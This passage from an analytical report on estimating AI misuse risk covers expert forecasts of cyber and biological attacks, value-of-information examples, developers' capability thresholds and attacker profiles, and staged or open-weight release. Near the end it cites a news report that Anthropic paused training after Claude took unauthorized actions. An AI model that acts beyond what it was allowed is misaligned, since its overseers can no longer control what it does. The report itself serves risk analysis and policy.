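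Even if the quantities really are more uncertain, there are three of them, and learning one leaves the other two unknown. Suppose an analyst's range for each quantity is a hundredfold from bottom to top, and the range for the chance of success is tenfold. If the factors are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the ranges combine as follows:

| What the analyst learns exactly | Remaining range for total damage |
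| --- | --- |
| Nothing | About 4,000-fold |
| The chance of success | About 2,900-fold |
| One of the three quantities | 1,000-fold |
| All three quantities | 10-fold |

The quantities are clearly the bigger problem here, but an analyst who learned the exact number of actors would still face a thousandfold range.

The two findings also come from different sources. The disagreement about quantities comes from the human panel on ransomware, while the comparison of factors covers all nine scenarios, eight of which had only simulated experts. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps because all five were profiles given to the same model, so their opinions weren't independent.

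A panel of nine can establish that well-informed people disagree about a factor, roughly by how much, and why. If the nine had been a random sample of cybersecurity experts, the typical expert's view would lie between their second-lowest and second-highest answers about 96 per cent of the time, but a view held by one expert in ten would have a 39 per cent chance of being missing from the panel. In fact, the nine were people who accepted an invitation to do a lot of difficult work, and they may have accepted because they already took the risk seriously.

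Adding experts would give a better estimate of expert opinion, but not necessarily of the number of attackers. All nine could be wrong together if they had learned about ransomware gangs from the same few reports. An analyst also can't safely rely on the experts who sound most certain. Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average, as someone who considered the others' views might do. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another. One participant's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because they had overlooked the second number.

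The calculated ranges also don't account for factors missing from the model. The model assumes that attackers can get past any safeguards and that defenders don't respond to AI with better defences, and both assumptions raise the estimated risk. It also omits kinds of attack that don't exist yet, which lowers the estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and consider comparisons between scenarios more useful.

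### Forecasts of an epidemic

Experts have even less to go on for biological attacks. *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015), published in *Science*, reports a Delphi study done because governments needed to know how likely an attack was to decide how tightly to control research that terrorists might misuse. The experts' estimates of the chance of a large biological attack within ten years covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent, so the average was a number that few of them believed.

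Ten years later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about world events, how AI would change the risk. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports their estimates of the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without any assumption and then assuming that AI had reached some specified level.

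| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3 per cent |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5 per cent |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25 per cent |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of orders for genetic material | 0.4 per cent |

According to the median expert, the risk would be five times as high if a model matched the best virologists at troubleshooting, and the safeguards would remove nearly nine-tenths of the increase in the influenza scenario. The estimates of what the safeguards would achieve are opinions that nobody had tested. The safeguards were also demanding. Developers would have to keep the parameters of leading models private and stop users from getting round the models' restrictions, and the major economies would have to make suppliers check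 both their customers and what they ordered.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, within months of the survey. The experts had been asked how this would change their estimate, and by their own answers it should have risen to about 1.5 per cent.

A later survey suggests that the estimate did not rise. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a very similar question before Active Site's laboratory trial had produced results. The median estimate was again 0.3 per cent. The two surveys had different respondents, and some in the second may not have known about o3's score. Or people may react more strongly to an imagined breakthrough than to a real one, which comes with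 evidence that the world hasn't changed very much. In any case, experts' forecasts of the risk if AI gains a capability are weak evidence of what they will believe once it does.

Parry and colleagues also compared each group's forecasts with the trial's results. In the trial, 6.6 per cent of volunteers finished the core tasks without models and 5.2 per cent with them. The superforecasters came closest, predicting 8 and 16 per cent, while the virologists predicted 30 and 40 per cent. There were only 17 virologists, so the ranking of the groups is uncertain, but the comparison is some evidence that knowing the laboratory work doesn't make someone good at predicting how beginners will cope with it.

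Forecasters predicted that a model working alone would reach a high score later than it did, and they were also premature in expecting novices to succeed with a model's help. People who underestimate the gap between what a model can do and what an unskilled person can achieve with it would likely make both mistakes. A panel that corrected only the first mistake might estimate the risk less accurately than before.

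### Putting willingness into the model

Neither survey separates uncertainty about what models can do from uncertainty about who would misuse them, and Parry's question counted laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for the research organisation GovAI, explicitly separates the two for one threat, an individual or tiny group that tries to start an epidemic.

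Righetti estimated how many people could carry out the work and what fraction of them would try in a given year. He estimated that about 89,000 people could do it today. That number would rise to about 981,000 if AI helped with planning and taught laboratory skills well enough for another tenth of science and engineering graduates to succeed. By his estimate, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would then rise from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent.

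In this calculation, the number of able people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because Righetti assumed that the newcomers were less inclined to try. He put the yearly rate of attempts at 0.3 per million for people with doctorates in laboratory biology and 0.03 per million for the graduates. With AI, he doubled the graduates' rate to 0.06, reasoning that some people would try only once they could succeed. The estimated risk is proportional to these rates, so if they were all ten times too high, the estimate would be too. There is almost no evidence that could reveal such an error, and tests of models provide none.

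His 90 per cent intervals are therefore wide, running from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent without the new AI abilities and from 0.15 to 13 per cent with them. The intervals overlap a great deal, but much of the uncertainty, such as how likely a release would be to spread, is the same in both cases. An analyst can therefore be fairly sure that the risk would rise without being at all sure where it started. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1 and 0.6 per cent. They had seen his figures first, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

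### When better information would change a decision

Information is useful for a decision only if some possible finding would lead to a different choice. Decision analysts call the expected benefit of such a finding the value of information. The most uncertain question is therefore not always the best one to investigate next.

In the earlier invented example, there are either 1 or 100 willing actors and the chance of success is either 0.01 or 0.1, which gives 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10 expected successes a year. Suppose all four outcomes are equally likely, and a developer will restrict a model if it expects more than 0.5 successes a year.

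| What the developer learns | Expected successes a year | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2.8 | Restrict |
| There is 1 willing actor | 0.055 | Release |
| There are 100 willing actors | 5.5 | Restrict |
| The success chance is 0.01 | 0.505 | Restrict |
| The success chance is 0.1 | 5.05 | Restrict |

Only learning the number of actors can change the decision. With one actor, the expected number of successes is below the limit of 0.5 at either success chance, and with a hundred, it is above the limit at either. Learning the success chance never brings the average below the limit, but the lower chance brings it very close, so learning the success chance would also be useful if the limit were slightly higher.

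Suppose each success does $100 million of damage and restricting the model costs $50 million a year in lost benefits. A developer with no further information will restrict the model, at a cost of $50 million. A developer who can find out the number of actors has an even chance of learning that there is only one, in which case it would release the model and expect $5.5 million in damage. Otherwise it would still restrict the model. Its average cost is about $27.8 million, so the information is worth up to $22.2 million a year. Knowing the exact chance of success would be worth nothing, even though it would reduce the uncertainty tenfold.

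The answer reverses with other numbers. Suppose there are either 5 or 20 willing actors, the chance of success is either 0.001 or 0.1, and the developer will tolerate at most 0.1 successes a year.

| What the developer learns | Expected successes a year | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.63 | Restrict |
| There are 5 willing actors | 0.25 | Restrict |
| There are 20 willing actors | 1.0 | Restrict |
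| The success chance is 0.001 | 0.0125 | Release |
| The success chance is 0.1 | 1.25 | Restrict |

In this case, the developer should spend its money on testing the model. Even exact intelligence on how many people wanted to attack would not help it decide.

Real information is never perfect, and even a fairly low error rate can remove its value. In the first example, suppose an intelligence service reports only one willing actor, and such reports are right nine times in ten. The remaining 10 per cent chance of a hundred actors keeps the expected number of successes at 0.6, so the developer should still restrict the model. The reports would have no value unless they were right more than about 92 per cent of the time, and few people would claim that accuracy for a count of hidden terrorists.

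In the second example, a search of the model has to meet a similar standard. If it detects a dangerous ability that is present 90 per cent of the time, and never raises a false alarm, a search that finds nothing lowers the expected number of successes only to 0.125, which is still too high. If the detection rate is 95 per cent, the figure falls to 0.07 and the developer can release. Better elicitation can raise the detection rate, but there is no obvious way to count hidden attackers more accurately. It may therefore make sense to spend more on studying the model, even when knowing the number of actors would be more valuable.

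After learning the result of Active Site's trial, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered the second survey lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. That drop would matter to someone who acts when the risk is above 0.25 per cent, but not to someone whose threshold is 0.1 or 1 per cent, because both medians are above 0.1 and below 1.

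Forecasters can also say how future results would change their estimates. If a repeat with newer models found that a quarter of the volunteers with models succeeded, against one in twenty without, the median estimate would rise to 0.7 per cent. If half of all participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3 per cent. A funder with a limit of 0.5 per cent could use these answers to decide whether to pay for another trial. The trial would be worth its cost only if there was a reasonable chance of a result that strong. But the median forecaster expected only 7 per cent of volunteers with models to succeed in 2026.

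Numerical risk models can help in the same way. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues suggest using them to find which further tests would reduce uncertainty most. That is a sensible first step, but as the examples show, the largest uncertainty isn't always the one that matters to the decision, so the analyst also needs to know where the limit is.

### Words, numbers and false precision

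One objection to numerical risk estimates is that they imply more knowledge than anyone has. A figure such as 0.15 per cent a year looks like a measurement, and a reader may remember it long after forgetting its uncertainty interval. Government agencies often prefer words for this reason, though British agencies give those words fixed meanings.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which assesses cyber threats to the United Kingdom, uses the same probability scale as other British intelligence analysts. "Almost certain" means a probability of about 95 per cent or more, "highly likely" about 80 to 90, "unlikely" about 25 to 35, and "realistic possibility" about 40 to 50, which is probably higher than most readers would guess. In May 2025, the NCSC applied the scale to AI in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of computer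 intrusion more effective, and that more states and other groups would highly likely gain access to AI tools as these spread. It also judged that there was a realistic possibility of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences didn't improve.

The scale defines how likely each statement is, but the statements themselves are vague. The forecast of "an expanded range" of attackers would be correct whether ten more groups appeared or ten thousand, so readers learn the direction of the change but not its size. The centre draws on classified intelligence and may well know more about the actors than SaferAI's panel did, but it can't convey that knowledge in a public statement of this kind.

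In a more specific judgement, NCSC thought it unlikely that anyone would develop advanced attacks automated from start to finish by 2027. Since then, an Anthropic model has completed AISI's simulated company networks without help, and Google has described software that finds and exploits flaws with no human involved. Neither is quite the kind of attack NCSC meant; the simulated networks, for example, were undefended. Even if such an attack does happen by 2027, it would not prove the forecast wrong, because "unlikely" means a 25 to 35 per cent chance. Testing the centre's forecasts would require collecting many of its "unlikely" judgements and checking whether about three in ten came true.

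Modellers accused of false precision reply that vague words hide disagreement. Two experts can agree that AI will "significantly" increase ransomware attacks when one expects a 20 per cent rise and the other a tenfold rise. Once they write down a number for each factor, they may find that they agree about the chance of success and differ only about how many new gangs will form. They then know what evidence to look for. Righetti defends his own estimates in the same way, and published his model as a web page where readers can enter their own assumptions.

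SaferAI's odd result on espionage, that AI slightly hinders the most skilled attackers, supports the reply, perhaps more than SaferAI intended. Readers might have accepted the same claim as a written judgement, because it would have sounded plausible. Because the researchers had published ranges and calculations, they could trace part of the effect to the simulated experts' tendency to leave out extreme values, an error that people could find and correct.

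But the reply justifies publishing numbers for people to argue about, not using them to decide whether a model is safe to release. A regulator who set a limit on expected yearly damage would be using them that way. The numbers also show where experts disagree only if the experts are real and independent. When simulated experts supply the estimates, close agreement may reflect only the tendencies of the model simulating them, in which case the narrow range is false precision.

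Numerical forecasts have another advantage when they can be checked against events. Murray and colleagues point out that a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage would be easy to check against yearly figures. This should work for common crimes if the predicted change is large, since ransom payments vary greatly from year to year anyway. It won't work for epidemics. In Parry's first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the yearly risk at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more. These estimates differ by a factor of at least 200, and a decade without an epidemic would do almost nothing to show which group was closer to the truth.

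Researchers can score people on related questions whose answers can be checked. Parry and colleagues ranked their participants by accuracy on 12 questions about the laboratory trial, then looked at the top 15's estimates of the risk of an epidemic. The median of those 15 estimates was 0.18 per cent, somewhat below the 0.3 per cent for the whole group. The middle half still ranged from 0.01 to 0.725 per cent.

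## How developers and governments decide when neither unknown is resolved

Developers have to decide whether to release a model while experts' estimates of the risk still differ by a factor of 100 or more. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published safety policies to guide such decisions. Every policy METR studied for the first edition, in August 2024, used capability thresholds. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the policies differ in how often the company tests, how much margin it leaves below a threshold, and whether it might have to delete a dangerous model or only pause work on it.

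### The attacker a policy has in mind

A capability threshold often specifies whom the model would help, so it contains a guess about the attacker. James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, collected the descriptions of attackers in the twelve policies as they stood in April 2026. Nine of the twelve compare as follows:

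| Developer | Attacker with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Cyber attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Moderately skilled, for instance with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background; moderately resourced teams with expert support | None described |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced states |
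| Magic | A malicious non-expert or expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Microsoft | People with a scientific or technical education; experts with doctorates | Anyone from a low-skilled actor to a well-resourced expert |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic technical background; experts; terrorists | Professional hackers |
| Cohere, Naver, Nvidia | None described | None described |

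Magic's policy describes its hacker in unusual detail, including an education, a deadline and a budget. Other policies use terms such as "well-resourced" without defining them. Microsoft and OpenAI want their elicitation to match what attackers could do, but Zhang points out that nobody can check this unless the policy specifies the attacker.

One example is the number of tries a model gets in a test. If a model completes a task in 2 per cent of its tries, an attacker who can make five tries has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success, and an attacker who can make a hundred has an 87 per cent chance.

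Companies also revise their descriptions. Most of the phrases that Zhang took from Anthropic's April policy still appear in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. However, the moderately resourced team with expert support is now a "well-resourced team", and a footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and help from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. OpenAI has kept its main document, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), since April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules.

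### Six attributes of an attacker

Zhang proposes that developers describe every attacker they worry about by the same six attributes, each divided into tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill with AI models | Types prompts into existing products | Extends what experts thought possible |
| Knowledge of the harmful field | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | One person or a cluster of up to four | An institution of 100 or more that keeps its knowledge when people leave |
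| Equipment and facilities | Whatever the public can get | Large facilities that can run for years |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Equipment has four tiers and the other attributes have five each, so there are 12,500 possible attacker profiles. Zhang used past attacks to set the tiers for money and time. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, while the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 and Aum's sarin programme about $69 million, in 2026 dollars. The evidence about time is weaker, because only 272 of the 1,360 cases in an American terrorism database had usable dates. For hackers, Zhang had figures only for how long they stayed inside a network before someone noticed, which leaves out the time they spent preparing.

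One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher who knows microbiology, works alone, has access to a university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and has spent several months on a plan. This person already has most of the knowledge, so testing whether a model can teach biology to novices would not show how much it could help someone like this. Zhang suggests testing how much the model helps with planning, using volunteers who have real expertise, a group that Amazon's trial excluded.

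The example also shows that the tiers are easy to confuse. Zhang writes that the researcher has little experience of AI beyond consumer products, but puts this person in the second tier for AI skill, which is for people who run their own models. Since Zhang invented the scale and still placed this attacker one tier too high, two companies using it may well disagree about where an attacker belongs.

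With a full profile, an evaluator knows whom to recruit, how long to let them work and how much to spend, and can tell whether two companies' results are comparable. But all six attributes concern means, not intent, so a developer could describe the graduate researcher in full and still not know whether there are fifty such people or none.

Zhang wants developers to write down their attacker profiles before testing, have an outside body audit them, and enter the results in a public registry, as economists do with trials. A company that got a worrying result would then find it harder to decide afterwards that it had only been concerned about weaker attackers.

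### When tests could not rule a danger out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, although it hadn't established that the model needed them. These safeguards are required for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had ruled out that danger for its earlier models but could no longer clearly do so. In July 2025, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

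In both cases, doubt was enough to trigger the safeguards. This was a reasonable way to deal with weak negative evidence because the safeguards were largely filters and monitoring for dangerous requests, which inconvenience some scientists but leave most customers unaffected. Acting on doubt is far more disruptive when the next step is to withhold the model.

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, according to its version log (Anthropic, 2026). Evaluators can't recruit such a programme for a trial the way they can recruit novices. By February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged that even extensive testing of Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't confidently rule out such help. It released the model despite this, and warned that a clear answer "may soon be difficult or impossible".

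Later that month Anthropic rewrote its policy. The new version separates what the company plans to do itself from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to alone. Anthropic's stated reason was that if a careful company paused, its least careful competitors might set the pace. But it also says that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. If testers can't rule out the danger for any new model, a rule that treats uncertain cases as dangerous stops being useful because it no longer distinguishes between models.

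On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. It based this on tests from the previous few days and on experts' assessments. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

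OpenAI later judged that the August warning was right. If the company had waited for a definite finding, it would have lost more than three weeks of time to prepare safeguards. But even a finding of Critical capability led to a restricted release, so the thresholds now affect who can use a capability more than whether the company offers the model at all.

### Uplift below the threshold

Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known kinds of weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Under the policy, this depends on whether a well-resourced team could use the model for work that would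 otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. The two statements are compatible because a model can make a team's work faster and more reliable even if the team still needs a specialist.

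The risk can rise a good deal before a model crosses the CB-2 threshold. Suppose ten teams each make one attempt a year, and a model raises each team's chance of success from 1 to 5 per cent. The expected number of successes rises fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, but the model stays below the threshold because every team still needs its specialist. Someone who read only that the model was below CB-2 would not learn of this increase.

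Anthropic revised the wording of CB-2 two weeks before it published the system card, to make it "better track the threat model of concern". The new wording is more precise, but outsiders can't tell whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold. For a model above CB-2, Anthropic commits to extending protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to recommending ways for governments to detect and respond to the threat, but it doesn't commit to withholding the model.

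### Capability thresholds and their critics

The main argument for capability thresholds is that people can test what a model can do. A company can run the tests before release, an outside team can repeat them, and everyone can see in advance what result would trigger action. Nobody can test malicious intent in this way, and a company that waited for proof of it might not get any until an attack happened.

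Critics reply that capability matters only because of the harm it might lead to. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, discuss limiting risk instead, for example by requiring that a model not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider this more principled because it addresses what people care about, but harder to apply because risk estimates are so unreliable. For now, they recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set their capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding about a model. They think regulators should eventually set the acceptable level of risk.

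Setting a capability threshold to keep risk acceptable requires assuming how many attacks people will attempt, and companies rarely state that assumption. Suppose a regulator will accept at most 0.1 additional successful attacks a year. If attackers make one attempt a year, a model may raise their chance of success by up to 10 percentage points. If they make 100 attempts, it may raise the chance for each by only 0.1 of a percentage point. Under Koessler and her colleagues' approach, which derives capability thresholds from risk thresholds, companies would have to state the number of attempts they assume, and others could then dispute it.

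Critics also complain that capability thresholds ignore marginal risk. They argue that if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, restricting a model prevents little harm and deprives doctors and security staff of a useful tool. Meta's 2025 framework took this position. As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it covered only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that existing tools and resources couldn't already produce at the same scale or cost, or for the same kind of attacker.

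This is a sound objection to restricting one model while ignoring the others, but it can mislead when several developers apply it separately. Suppose an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of success without advanced models, 28 per cent with company A's model and 30 per cent with company B's.

| Who restricts their model | Attacker's chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | 30 per cent |
| Only A | 30 per cent |
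| Only B | 28 per cent |
| Both | 20 per cent |

If each company assumes the other will release its model, A can argue that its own restraint would achieve nothing, and B that its restraint would achieve very little. Both might then release, though they could have prevented the whole increase if both had held back. Anthropic described this problem when it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. OpenAI also allows for it and may adjust its requirements if other developers release high-risk systems without comparable safeguards, according to a newsletter article, *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

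Small increases can also add up over time, as Wallace and colleagues warned. If each new model raises attackers' chance of success by a tenth over the last one, the chance after ten models will be 2.6 times what it was, even though comparing each model with the latest alternatives would have shown only a small marginal risk. Anthropic avoids this in CB-2 by comparing its models with a world in which the best available AI dates from 2023. But a fixed baseline can overstate what a new model adds, because it counts help that attackers could now get from many other models. A company could report both comparisons, using the fixed baseline to show how far the danger has grown and the latest alternatives to show what its own decision would change.

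The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tries to address both sides' concerns in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, voluntary guidance whose second draft, from January 2025, emphasises marginal risk. NIST asks developers to describe the threats they foresee, including the kinds of actor involved, then measure how much the model would help and manage the risk before release. This is probably the best order, but developers would still have to estimate who the actors are.

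### Measures that need less knowledge

Some measures reduce risk even if the developer knows little about either unknown. The most recent major example came in November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes his explanation but gives the length of the pause as six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* makes clear that the six weeks refer to a separate delay in training the next model.

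*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. A company can measure how often its filters fail without knowing who will attack. But it still needs some idea of how hard attackers will try, since filters that stop a casual attacker may not stop a professional.

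Staged release means giving a model to a small group first and adding users gradually. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic now release models first to selected partners. Google did the same in September, temporarily withholding Gemini 4 Argon from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Early users may discover abilities that testers missed, and the developer can then strengthen its safeguards before more people have access.

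The developer learns much less about attackers. If one in 10,000 members of the public is malicious, 500 people chosen at random would include no malicious users about 95 per cent of the time, and selected partners are even less likely to include one. A first stage without misuse is therefore almost no evidence about what will happen when the model is released to everyone.

Verified access limits a dangerous capability to people whose identity and work the developer has checked. For example, Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters. If checks stop 95 per cent of attackers, and all the attackers are equally able, the expected number of successes falls by 95 per cent, however many attackers there are and whatever their chance of success. The developer can therefore know that the checks help without knowing either number, but it needs both to judge whether the remaining risk is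 acceptable.

In practice, the attackers who get through are likely to be the most able. Suppose the 95 attackers stopped by the checks would each have had a 1 per cent chance of success, and the five who get through each have a 10 per cent chance. The checks then cut the expected number of successes by about two-thirds, from 1.45 to 0.5. They would also have done little against someone like Bruce Ivins, if the FBI was right about him, because his job gave him a legitimate reason for access.

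Early access for defenders aims instead to make attacks less likely to succeed. Repairing a software flaw protects the system against every attacker who would have used it, so nobody has to know who those attackers are. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Amodei said the company had planned to release the model widely in February 2026 but delayed this by four months to build safeguards, according to a Russian news article, *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026).

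The benefit of early access depends on how quickly people install repairs. Zhang cites an estimate by Epoch AI that open-weight models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. A hospital that takes two years to update its equipment would still be vulnerable when attackers could download a model as good as the one that found the flaw. Amodei also worries that other developers could train models on Claude's answers, giving those models its dangerous abilities without its safeguards. This would leave defenders less time. Early access is less useful against biological weapons, because developing and producing a vaccine usually takes much longer than fixing a program.

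Governments have mostly required developers to disclose how they manage these risks, and have left the release decision to them. In the United States, a mid-2026 executive order requires federal agencies to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Intelligence services may know things about attackers that no company does, so this access could combine knowledge of what models can do with knowledge of who would misuse them. However, a company can decline to take part, and outsiders can't check the threshold for coverage because it is classified.

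### Why publishing a model's parameters is different

All these measures depend on the developer being able to reverse its decision, which it can't do for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A mistake about either unknown is then permanent, and the developer may never learn of it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much being able to correct a mistake can be worth. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that testers missed a dangerous ability in a model. If they did, misuse of that ability would do $100 million of damage a month for three years.

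| How the developer releases the model | Damage if the ability exists | Expected damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted, and the developer stops the misuse after a month | $100 million | $10 million |
| Hosted, and the developer stops the misuse after a year | $1.2 billion | $120 million |
| With open weights | $3.6 billion | $360 million |

The developer knows equally little on the day of release in all three cases. The difference comes entirely from what it can do later, so hosting a model is worth much less if nobody monitors it properly. In this example, an open release would need at least $350 million in extra benefits to be justified over hosting with good monitoring, or $240 million over hosting with slow monitoring.

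Those benefits can be large. Researchers can study and improve an open-weight model freely, defenders can run it on private data, and a few companies don't control who may use it. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, withholding a new one would prevent only part of the expected damage, because much of the misuse would happen anyway. OpenAI reasoned partly this way when it compared gpt-oss with existing models. The case for caution is strongest for the first open-weight model to offer a dangerous ability.

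Zhang notes that British and American government bodies have recognised restrictions on open-weight releases as one of the strongest available safeguards, but that they have no clear procedure for deciding when to use them. He also finds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published very little about the attackers they have in mind, although they have the most reason to think about attackers before release.

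A developer that wants to publish a model's parameters could host the model for several months first. During that time, it could watch for misuse, let outsiders look for abilities it had missed, and cancel the open release if they found something serious. It would still have to test altered versions itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.
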